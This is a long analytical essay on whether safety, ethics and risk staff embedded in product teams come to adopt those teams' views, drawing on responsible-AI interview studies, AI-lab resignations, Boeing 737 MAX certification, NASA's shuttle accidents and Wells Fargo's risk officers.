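Staff at AI companies often own shares in their employer, as Joe Carlsmith acknowledged when he wrote about distorted incentives before joining Anthropic. Shares need separate treatment because they don't depend on who manages the employee. A colleague in the home function who has never met Hanne's host team gains from a successful launch just as she does. Changing who Hanne reports to can remove the product manager's influence over her pay, but she still has a financial interest in the launch.

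In the launch model, shares increase h₁ if an ambitious success raises the company's value more than a modest one. Landier and colleagues show that a reviewer is a weaker check the more she gains from the upside of what she reviews. Suppose the reviewer who gets 0.5 from her appraisal for either success also holds shares that add 0.3 after an ambitious success and 0.05 after a modest one. With the team's gains unchanged, the modest launch is worth about 0.27 to the team and the ambitious one 0.29, so the check fails even though the product manager has no say in her appraisal.

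The model counts every failure as zero, but shares can also lose value. If the reviewer loses 0.1 when a launch fails, the two payoffs become about 0.25 and 0.20, and the team follows the evidence again. A large holding could therefore make a reviewer more careful about a disaster that would ruin the company. Share options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, have less of this effect because the holder can let them lapse when the price falls. Neither shares nor options make her much more careful about harm to other people. If the assistant leaks a few thousand users' private details and most of those users never find out, the share price may not move.

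## What do safety and ethics staff in technology firms report?

Safety and ethics staff rarely report that a product team has changed their judgment. In interviews and resignation letters, they mostly describe short deadlines, work that earns them no credit and leaders who don't want to delay a launch. These accounts are self-reports, and most of the interview studies concern "responsible AI" staff, who look for problems such as biased or unexplained decisions, so few participants had a job quite like Hanne's.

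### Working to the product team's timetable

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff often have to fit their checks into timelines and budgets that model developers or product teams have set. Participants in two studies, from 2024 and 2025, said they ran only surface-level tests for bias because they lacked time for deeper analysis. Leaders frequently pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

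The count of 120 studies is less conclusive than it sounds. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. Many people have therefore reported feeling rushed, but hardly any studies have measured how rushing affected their findings. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they reviewed.

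Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, call such staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to win support for ethics inside the company, much as a founder does for a new business. They struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches.

Companies can also want something narrow from these staff. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) examines "ethics owners", the employees whom technology companies make responsible for ethics. Deng and colleagues cite it for the finding that companies sometimes told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of actively looking for harmful biases. By that standard, Hanne's 4% leak rate would hardly count as a problem until the press learned of it.

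### Work that doesn't fit the appraisal

The fullest account of appraisal comes from Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fifteen had official responsible-AI roles, and the other 11 did the work in their own time. More than half worked on it alone.

Most of the 26 said no available measure captured what their work achieved. Their companies' performance reviews did not account for it, and one interviewee said many volunteers couldn't work out how to describe it in their own reviews. Most commonly, people said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue.

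Staff embedded in product teams often had to translate their work into the team's standard measures, such as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). Hanne's confirmation step would do badly on these measures, since it adds a click that users didn't want and may reduce the number of mails they send. She could honestly argue, as some interviewees did, that fixing a leak before launch is cheaper than fixing it afterwards. But if she has to make her case in clicks every year, she has a reason to choose problems whose solutions also raise clicks. The interviews show that staff feel this pressure, but not whether anyone's choice of problems changed.

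Around 2020, people who documented a model's tests usually did so on their own initiative. Some employers have since begun to give credit for this work. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which some practitioners' performance targets had come to include documenting tests well. Practitioners also worry that documentation will become a box-ticking exercise.

### Goodwill and reorganisations

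Staff without formal authority rely on colleagues who trust them. Rakova and colleagues found that whether interviewees could resolve an ethical dispute often depended on their close relationships in the company. Several said colleagues listened to them because of their seniority. One person collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions, and "people weren't open for scrutinization".

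Ali and colleagues likewise found that ethics workers relied on influence and charisma, often at high personal risk. They concluded that this risk may be especially severe for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Goodwill is a poor basis for a check because the reviewer loses some of it whenever she objects. Hanne got the confirmation step in an afternoon because the engineers liked her. If she asks for a two-week delay, they may stop bringing her problems over lunch, and no rule would oblige them to continue.

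Ali and colleagues report that companies reorganise teams so often that ethics workers lose the relationships and knowledge they depend on. These reshuffles could either reduce capture or worsen it. Separating Hanne from the forty people whose launch she has come to think of as her own might make her stricter, but her new colleagues would owe her nothing and wouldn't yet tell her what is wrong with their product. Some of the people Rakova's team interviewed had left their organisations by October 2020, within about a year of their interviews.

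### Staff who think embedding helps

Interviewees have also described embedding as an improvement. When Rakova and colleagues asked what made responsible-AI work easier, people mentioned roles that cut across departments, including roles embedded in product groups. They also mentioned accountability built into the normal workflow, internal review boards and the chance to escalate problems to management. These arrangements were still uncommon. Because people named them together, we can't tell from the interviews how much embedding helped by itself.

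Research on privacy staff supports a similar combination. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose work Rakova and colleagues draw on, recommended that companies have a privacy professional who can work across departments, build privacy expertise inside the business units, and put privacy on the board's agenda. They also found that vague privacy laws could give these professionals more influence, because companies had to rely on their judgment about what the law required.

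The legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, and his findings were less encouraging. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he reported that privacy barely figured in how they designed products, whatever the chief privacy officer intended. This supports putting privacy staff closer to the engineers, since a policy set at the top was evidently not reaching them, but it doesn't show what happens to the staff who are moved.

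The change over time is also modestly encouraging. Studies from before 2023 often describe people checking for bias only after a public complaint, or finding it by accident. According to Deng and colleagues, many AI teams in studies from 2024 and 2025 considered possible biases while they were still deciding what to build. Embedding is supposed to achieve this early involvement, but developers doing their own checks could produce the same result. The most specific first-hand account of greater influence still comes from Gregoriy Zhikarev, the JP Morgan risk manager.

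### Twelve launches at OpenAI

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models and helped draft its Preparedness Framework before he resigned. He explained his reasons in The Atlantic in October 2026, writing that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was not taking the care he thought necessary (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). He criticised OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge, and wanted protections more like those in aviation and nuclear power.

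*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the departing staffer, who did not accuse his colleagues of bad faith. He wrote that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". That description would fit people who see the danger clearly but never have enough time, and equally people who have gradually accepted the company's idea of enough time and don't see it as a compromise.

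OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". In the week Robinson's essay appeared, the company shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

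The cancelled launch is better evidence than the statements, because OpenAI gave something up by cancelling. But the company and Robinson may both be right. A company can stop a release that clearly fails a test and still give its staff too little time to look for dangers that have no test. Robinson's complaint was about culture, and one cancelled launch is weak evidence about the launches that went ahead.

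Other staff who left recently have described a conflict between their values and their work. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a letter that mentioned constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". The same week Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label them and not let them influence answers, but she feared that the advertising business "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports both resignations. Hitzig was predicting OpenAI's future conduct, and neither she nor Sharma described a safety reviewer whose reports had softened.

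### Contested dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in early January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that the stated reason was sexual discrimination. Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone. Before her dismissal, she had opposed a planned ChatGPT mode for adult conversations and raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation. Tech Brew drew attention to the timing. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

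The timing doesn't show whether the company dismissed Beiermeister over the complaint or used it as a pretext for removing a critic. Either way, she had not been captured, since she had objected to a product that her employer wanted to launch. Her dismissal could still discourage the remaining staff from objecting if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that she lost her job for doing so.

A similar problem arose when three alignment and safety researchers left OpenAI, as the Wall Street Journal reported on 2 October. The company said it had parted with them because they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, replied that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information mattered a great deal. The exchange appears in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026),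 an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Achiam has a point, because researchers still at OpenAI need to know whether the three had leaked a trade secret or shown a safety finding to the wrong person. If the company doesn't explain, a cautious employee will probably avoid sharing either kind of information.

### Fear, exchange or conversion?

Most of this testimony is evidence of pressure, which is only a possible cause of capture. Robinson and Beiermeister objected, and so did Jan Leike. When he left OpenAI in 2024, Leike said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). A captured employee would not have had such a disagreement, or would have hidden it.

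Fear is the easiest of the three forms to find, at least in anonymous interviews. Some of Rakova's interviewees described responsible AI as a "taboo topic" at work. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. Personal insecurity and employers' incentives limited what the engineers could do about these concerns, and even those with a fairly strong position often lacked the power to resolve them. These engineers were not safety staff, whose job at least entitles them to raise a concern.

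Across the studies in Deng and colleagues' review, practitioners repeatedly said that they couldn't do the work to the standard they wanted and feared it was becoming a formality. This is the closest thing to a sign of capture through fear or exchange, but it would be capture only if their official reports kept presenting shallow checks as thorough ones. Checking this would mean comparing the reports with the interviews, which is very hard because interviewees are kept anonymous so that they can talk freely.

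Exchange appears mostly in career choices. Some practitioners said that many of their colleagues avoided responsible-AI work and chose projects with more resources. This reduces the number of safety staff but doesn't capture anyone. The embedded staff who described their work in terms of clicks are closer to exchange in Hanne's sense, because they were adjusting what they reported to fit what the product team rewarded.

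There is more theory than testimony about sincere conversion. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on interviews with technology employees and on internal documents, Waldman argues that companies influence how their staff think about privacy. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) makes a related argument about AI bias. Practitioners in various roles and industries described workplaces that valued speed and measurable results over ethical reflection, and the study interprets ethical compromise partly as a mental adaptation to workplaces that equate productivity with success. Something similar may have happened to Hanne, but the adaptation is the researchers' explanation for what practitioners said about their workplaces.

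### Who speaks and who stays silent

Public testimony distorts the picture of capture in two ways. People who leave in protest talk the most, so pressure and conflict seem more common than they are. Staff who have come to share the product team's views don't report capture, because they don't think anything has gone wrong.

Suppose 100 safety engineers work in product teams. Ten resign over a disagreement, and five of them publish their reasons. Of the 90 who stay, the product teams may have won over five or 60. The public would read the same five essays either way, all by people who had resisted. Asking the 90 wouldn't necessarily help, because an engineer who had been won over and one whose team really is careful would both say that the reviews are working well.

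Money also affects who speaks. After Robinson's essay, one commenter quoted by 爱范儿 proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Another joked that people find their moral compass once their descendants no longer need to work. Disclosure would be useful. A less cynical reading of the joke is that someone with enough money no longer needs the next promotion or a good reference, so she is freer to say what she thinks. Those with the most to fear, such as junior staff who need the salary, would then be missing from the public debate even though they had never changed their minds.

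Interview studies avoid part of this problem because they reach people who are still in their jobs and can promise them anonymity, but they have their own bias. Rakova and colleagues found participants partly by asking interviewees to recommend others, and 11 of their 26 cared enough to do the work unpaid. An engineer who had adopted her product team's view of launches would be unlikely to volunteer for that work, and her former allies might not think to recommend her for an interview.

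Interviewing the same people again avoids losing track of those whose views drift. Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of the results, the practitioners thought that AI ethics had come to be treated as more important. They may well have been right, since other studies from those years found the same. But a practitioner whose own standards had slipped between the interviews would also have thought that things were getting better.

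## What happened to safety staff inside aerospace programmes?

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives gathered about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, its regulator, airlines and others. The records include emails in which a safety engineer at Boeing questioned the design more than two years before the first crash. Outsiders have no comparable records from an AI developer. Investigators also examined the American space agency, NASA, after it lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. At both Boeing and NASA, safety staff depended on the organisation whose work they were checking. The records show close colleagues explaining away concerns, and safety staff saying little in meetings. They seldom show a safety engineer's judgment changing.

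### Working for Boeing and for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of airliner before any airline can put it into service in the United States. The FAA has limited staff, and a manufacturer's own engineers know the aircraft better, so the law lets the agency delegate certification work to them. Since 2005 it has done this through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The FAA authorises a company, and a unit of the company's employees approves designs and witnesses tests on the agency's behalf.

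When Boeing was developing the MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, known as authorised representatives. They used the FAA's authority and were supposed to represent its interests, but Boeing paid and supervised them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, calls this an inherent conflict of interest. Earlier FAA investigations had found representatives acting for Boeing instead of the agency. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its unit would not advocate for the company.

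Before ODA, the FAA appointed these engineers individually and kept in regular touch with them. One engineer who worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. Under ODA, Boeing appointed the representatives, and its managers and advisers passed information between them and the FAA's experts. This saved the FAA from answering many enquiries, but the agency also had less to do with the representatives' careers and heard less from them.

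The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

Delegation had a good record. Aviation authorities around the world use it, the FAA had used it for more than 50 years, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The committee thought this success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

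### Boeing's survey of its representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and four-fifths of that group had perceived it more than once. Some 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. In their comments, representatives blamed heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles.

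Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report pressure. But a person can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

If the unit was about as large in 2016 as it was later, only a third of it responded to the survey, and people who had felt pressure may have been more willing to respond. The committee's summary also says that 39% "had experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure. Even so, the figures come from inside the company and were collected before anyone knew the aircraft would crash. They are evidence of fear and pressure, but they can't show how many representatives had sincerely adopted their managers' view.

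### Three decisions about the 737 MAX

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, a faulty reading activated MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who was also an authorised representative asked colleagues by email whether the aircraft was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, and the same engineer recommended looking into it further. Boeing held a review meeting, and the minutes record "no real requirement violation" and no need for a redesign to deal with false readings, because other systems would also be reacting to the failure. Boeing later told the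 committee that its experts had expected pilots to manage the condition with well-understood techniques.

House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff found that nobody had passed this representative's concerns to the FAA. Boeing clearly hadn't captured the representative's judgment in 2015, because the representative's question identified a weakness that contributed to both crashes. In 2016, the representative may have accepted the answer, or may have disagreed and gone no further. Which of these happened matters for diagnosing capture, but the FAA was uninformed either way.

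In the second case, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. The committee found no sign that any of the four told the FAA about the finding, though no rule specifically required them to.

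The result stayed in the documents year after year, so these representatives did not hide it from colleagues. They may have taken a narrow view of their duties. Hanne would be doing something similar if she left the 4% leak rate in her team's files and assumed the launch reviewers would ask for it if they needed it.

The third decision looks most like capture. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and an authorised representative approved this. A Boeing lawyer replied in 2020 that the team had merely decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that, according to the same record, staff were to use the name internally and call it an addition to speed trim externally. The stated reason was the burden of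 scrutiny, and nothing about the risk had changed. But a single approval doesn't show a lasting shift, and nobody has published what this representative decided in other cases.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's new reporting lines

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve new members of a company's unit and allows fines when the company's managers interfere with the members' work. It also ordered an expert review of companies such as Boeing. The statute, as reproduced in CounselStack's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*, gave the FAA 30 days to convene the panel, which did not meet until March 2023.

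Boeing had begun reorganising by then. In 2019 it decided that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, and it opened an internal portal called Speak Up for confidential reports. In 2021 it separated the administration of the ODA unit from the design engineers and the business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise ODA unit members who had concerns about their work.

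The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA published the panel's findings in February 2024 in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not eliminated them. Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it uses to decide whom to furlough. Some ODA unit members who had raised concerns about interference described changes in their leaders' behaviour or new assignments they hadn't asked for.

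Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The change had happened "on paper", but written procedures still described the old structure. Each engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over the engineer's pay and career, also took part in Boeing's annual audit of the engineer's delegated work. This kind of dependence, a risk identified in economists' models of appraisal, continued after a reorganisation meant to end it.

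Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems. That may work well with a good manager, but the panel couldn't establish whether anyone recorded and resolved those reports systematically. It also learned that a manager who decided appraisals and promotions might investigate a complaint from his own reporting chain.

Separation had costs too. Some engineers had become reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members, because others might treat a heated conversation as interference. Unit members at sites far from Boeing's main factories felt isolated. The FAA panel heard that pressure could also come from the agency, whose staff asked unit members to report on matters outside their delegated work.

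The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working and received none. The panel's evidence was mostly interviews, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees beforehand. This evidence can show that managers have opportunities to retaliate, but not how often they do. Repeating the 2016 survey with the same questions would be an obvious way to find out whether pressure has fallen.

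In its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one. A law passed in May 2024 set a deadline for ODA unit members to complete ethics training.

The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September it proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations that included interference with the unit. According to the agency, a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The violations dated from September 2023 to February 2024, when the panel was at work. Later in September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that allow individual aircraft to fly,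 a task the agency had taken back after the crashes. The pressure on the unit member suggests that the reforms had not changed how everyone at Boeing behaved, though the member's finding suggests that unit members can still judge independently under such pressure.

### How damage became normal on the space shuttle

NASA's shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Engineers had first seen gas damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but they studied it and concluded that the seal had enough margin, and the shuttles kept flying. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage that earlier flights had survived.

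The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. A group finds a departure from its standard, explains why it is tolerable, and then treats it as the new standard. Vaughan argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was an acceptable risk. If she is right, looking for a manager who broke the rules would miss the cause.

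Hanne's team could do the same by judging the assistant's next version against 1.5% instead of the original 1%. Her change of mind would then be especially hard to notice, because her colleagues would be changing theirs at the same time.

The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying in the cold, but the company's managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion. It called NASA's safety programme "silent" and recommended a stronger, independent safety office.

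### What the Columbia investigators found

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, and again all seven crew members died. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which it had pictures. NASA's requirements did not allow this, but the agency had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan worked with the Board, which saw the same pattern as in the O-ring decisions.

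While Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the wing asked for pictures of it, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Board observed that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have been asking for proof that it was safe. Safety staff attended the important meetings but were passive and gave the engineers no other way to raise their concerns.

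The Board connected this silence to the way NASA organised and paid for safety. The shuttle's safety organisations depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which weakened their standing as independent advisers. The safety office at headquarters set policy but had no direct authority over the safety staff working on the shuttle, which in Hanne's terms is at best a dotted line.

The safety staff may also have said little because they lacked the knowledge to object. NASA had cut the shuttle workforce heavily in the 1990s, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the safety organisation's weak analysis as well as its lack of independence. Investigators can't easily separate the effects of limited expertise and limited independence after an accident. Paying the same people from another budget would not have given them the expertise to challenge the engineers' analysis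 of the foam strike.

### NASA's technical authority

The Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle, which would control the technical requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Letting the authority define anomalies would directly address normalisation, because the team that wanted to fly could no longer reclassify a recurring fault as routine.

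NASA set up a version of the Board's proposal in 2005 under its chief engineer, who made named senior engineers responsible for particular technical standards. In 2006 it replaced this with an arrangement that works through the field centres, where its engineers are based. Technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health work alongside each programme, but they have their own reporting lines to headquarters and funding that the programme does not control. The programme manager still runs the programme but needs the relevant authority's agreement to accept a risk to human life, and either side can take a disagreement up to the head of NASA. The authorities belong to the same centres that do the programmes' work, which makes them less separate than the Board proposed but keeps them close enough to the work to understand it.

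The shuttle's second flight after Columbia tested the new arrangements. At the readiness review in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against launching because foam might still come off one part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, and the flight returned safely in July.

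The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right, any more than earlier safe flights had shown that foam was harmless. But Griffin knew who objected and why, and had to give a reason for going ahead. On Columbia's last flight, the engineers' worries had mostly failed to reach anyone who could act on them. Still, one launch is weak evidence about a whole system, and two of NASA's most senior officials could object more safely than an engineer of Hanne's rank.

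### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Boeing's representatives could, at least in principle, take a concern outside the company to the FAA, which can refuse a certificate or ground an aircraft and has no product of its own to launch. But an outside regulator may also come under the industry's influence. Only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety staff answered an agency survey, but 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. The FAA panel heard of cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with the agency's managers that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either.

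Aviation also has detailed legal standards, which the manufacturer cannot rewrite before a launch. AI developers have some legal duties on severe risks, but they choose many of their own tests and thresholds. Hanne wrote her 1% standard herself and could drop a third of the messages used to test it. A legal standard would have made that harder, but it might also have narrowed her attention. At Boeing, the absence of a "requirement violation" helped to close a question about a fatal weakness, and four representatives kept quiet about a test result that no rule required them to report.

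The largest difference may be the accident record. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreckage and the flight data, and can often trace the cause to a part or a decision. Aviation engineers can cite decades of such findings to a manager who thinks a failure is unlikely. Hanne has few past cases to cite when her colleagues call an attack contrived, and a leak of private mail may never be noticed. Even a long record helps only if people use it. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 in which the type of sensor that gave MCAS false readings had failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted, and NASA had pictures of foam coming off on dozens of flights.

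## What happened to risk officers inside bank business lines?

Cases at two American banks show that a risk officer's reporting line matters, but that reporting outside the business line is not always enough to prevent a large loss. At Wells Fargo, the risk officer for the branch network reported to the executive who ran it, while employees there opened possibly millions of accounts without customers' consent. At JPMorgan, the head of market risk in an investment unit had reported to the bank's chief risk officer for almost three years when the unit lost more than $6 billion. Investigators searched emails and questioned staff at both banks, but they already knew the outcome when they began, and many of their witnesses had reason to blame someone else.

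### Wells Fargo's Community Bank

Wells Fargo's Community Bank had over 6,000 branches and set its staff sales goals for accounts, cards and other products. Managers called the yearly targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Some employees, afraid of losing their jobs, opened accounts customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016.

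Claudia Russ Anderson was the group risk officer of Wells Fargo's Community Bank from 2004 to 2016. For most of that time she reported directly to Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank. She had a secondary reporting line to Wells Fargo's chief operational risk officer and, from autumn 2013, to Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer. Wells Fargo told division heads to run their businesses as if they owned them. Loughlin could try to persuade Tolstedt to make changes but could not order them, whereas a reviewer in Landier and colleagues' model can refuse what a team proposes.

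The bank's independent directors described the results in their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which their lawyers conducted 100 interviews. In 2012 a regional leader told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic, and Tolstedt later told the leader to stop talking to Loughlin. Witnesses said that Russ Anderson was "running interference" for Tolstedt by filtering what reached other control officers. Russ Anderson told the head of internal investigations that his reporting made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". In 2014 central risk staff wanted a presentation to senior managers to describe the current state of the problem. Russ Anderson wrote that she would rather do this verbally, because regulators would review the slides.

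Wells Fargo's directors also credited her with helping improve the systems for detecting misconduct. They thought she and Tolstedt had probably held back information to deal with the problem on their own terms, rather than to encourage bad behaviour. If so, she resembles Hanne, who left three small problems out of a report for the sake of a larger one.

The directors were not neutral, since the board had overseen the bank throughout. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, criticised the report for neglecting the board's role. The report does list three things the board should have done better, including centralising the risk staff sooner.

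### The case against Claudia Russ Anderson

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought charges against Russ Anderson in January 2020. Five years later its acting head fined her $10 million and banned her from banking. The *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that she had failed to challenge the sales goals, control the misconduct or escalate it to Loughlin, and that she had misled the OCC's examiners.

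In May 2015 the examiners asked how many people the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct. According to their notes, Russ Anderson mentioned 30 and later another 160. She knew by then that the figure was at least 1,000 a year. In her defence, she said the OCC already had the information.

The decision also criticised the team she managed, whose job was to detect misconduct. In 2014 the team received 10,964 allegations that did not go straight to the bank's investigators, and it passed on only 693 of them, about 6%. The team also searched account data for employees who moved money to make new accounts look active. From July 2014 it flagged only those above the 99.99th percentile for such activity, about four people a month. In April 2015 it lowered the threshold to the 99.95th percentile, which raised the number to about 18. A threshold that high keeps the investigators' workload manageable,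 but it also makes the problem look tiny to anyone who sees only the number of people flagged.

Russ Anderson appealed to a federal court, and the OCC settled before the court ruled. The *Consent Order* (2025), issued that October, set aside the decision and imposed no penalty. She admitted nothing, and the order states that it is not a ruling on the merits. She may work in banking again if she shows the order to the head of any bank that wants to hire her. An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that the agency's cases had been "warranted and fully supported". In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, Russ Anderson said that settling for nothing "tells you everything you need to know". The emails and sworn testimony are still evidence of what people at the bank wrote and remembered, but the OCC's conclusions about her no longer have legal force.

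It is hard to say which form of capture, if any, this was. Russ Anderson testified that she had worried a hastily prepared presentation would later have "a blowback at me", which suggests fear. She also testified that 3,477 dismissals for sales misconduct in about three years "didn't concern" her. After the settlement, when nobody at Wells Fargo controlled her pay, she told American Banker that the bank was no different from its competitors and that 5,300 dismissals in five years was less than one per branch per year. The arithmetic is right, but the total includes only the people the bank caught. She may have believed this all along or been defending her reputation.

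Russ Anderson was already a credit officer in the retail business when she suggested to its head, John Stumpf, that he hire someone to oversee operational risk. Two days later he gave her the job. She may have seen risk the way the business did from her first day as its risk officer, in which case her judgment never shifted and she was not captured. A company can avoid that problem by choosing someone else, but a new reporting line would not change what she already believed.

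### Were officers outside the business any stricter?

Wells Fargo's other divisions had group risk officers with similar reporting lines. Loughlin testified that they brought problems to him sooner than Russ Anderson did. If he was right, reporting primarily to the business made it easier for risk officers to stay silent but did not guarantee that they would. However, Loughlin had a personal stake in his testimony because the OCC had pursued him too, and he settled for $1.25 million.

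Senior risk staff outside the Community Bank also underestimated the problem. The chief operational risk officer knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year but considered that a low and stable number for such a large business. Loughlin was more worried and got the issue onto the board's list of significant risks in early 2014. By December he was telling a director there was a "good story" about Tolstedt's improvements. Two months later, the risk report to the board lowered the risk rating for sales practices from high to medium.

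Part of the explanation is that both officers depended on the Community Bank for information. Loughlin said Russ Anderson became more open after her dotted line moved to him, though never open enough. But the chief operational risk officer had the most alarming number and found it reassuring, so better information alone might not have changed her judgment.

In 2016 Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from its divisions into the central risk organisation, with another 1,100 due to follow in 2017. Group risk officers now reported directly to the chief risk officer. This was a large change for a bank whose managers had long believed that decentralised risk management helped it through the 2008 financial crisis.

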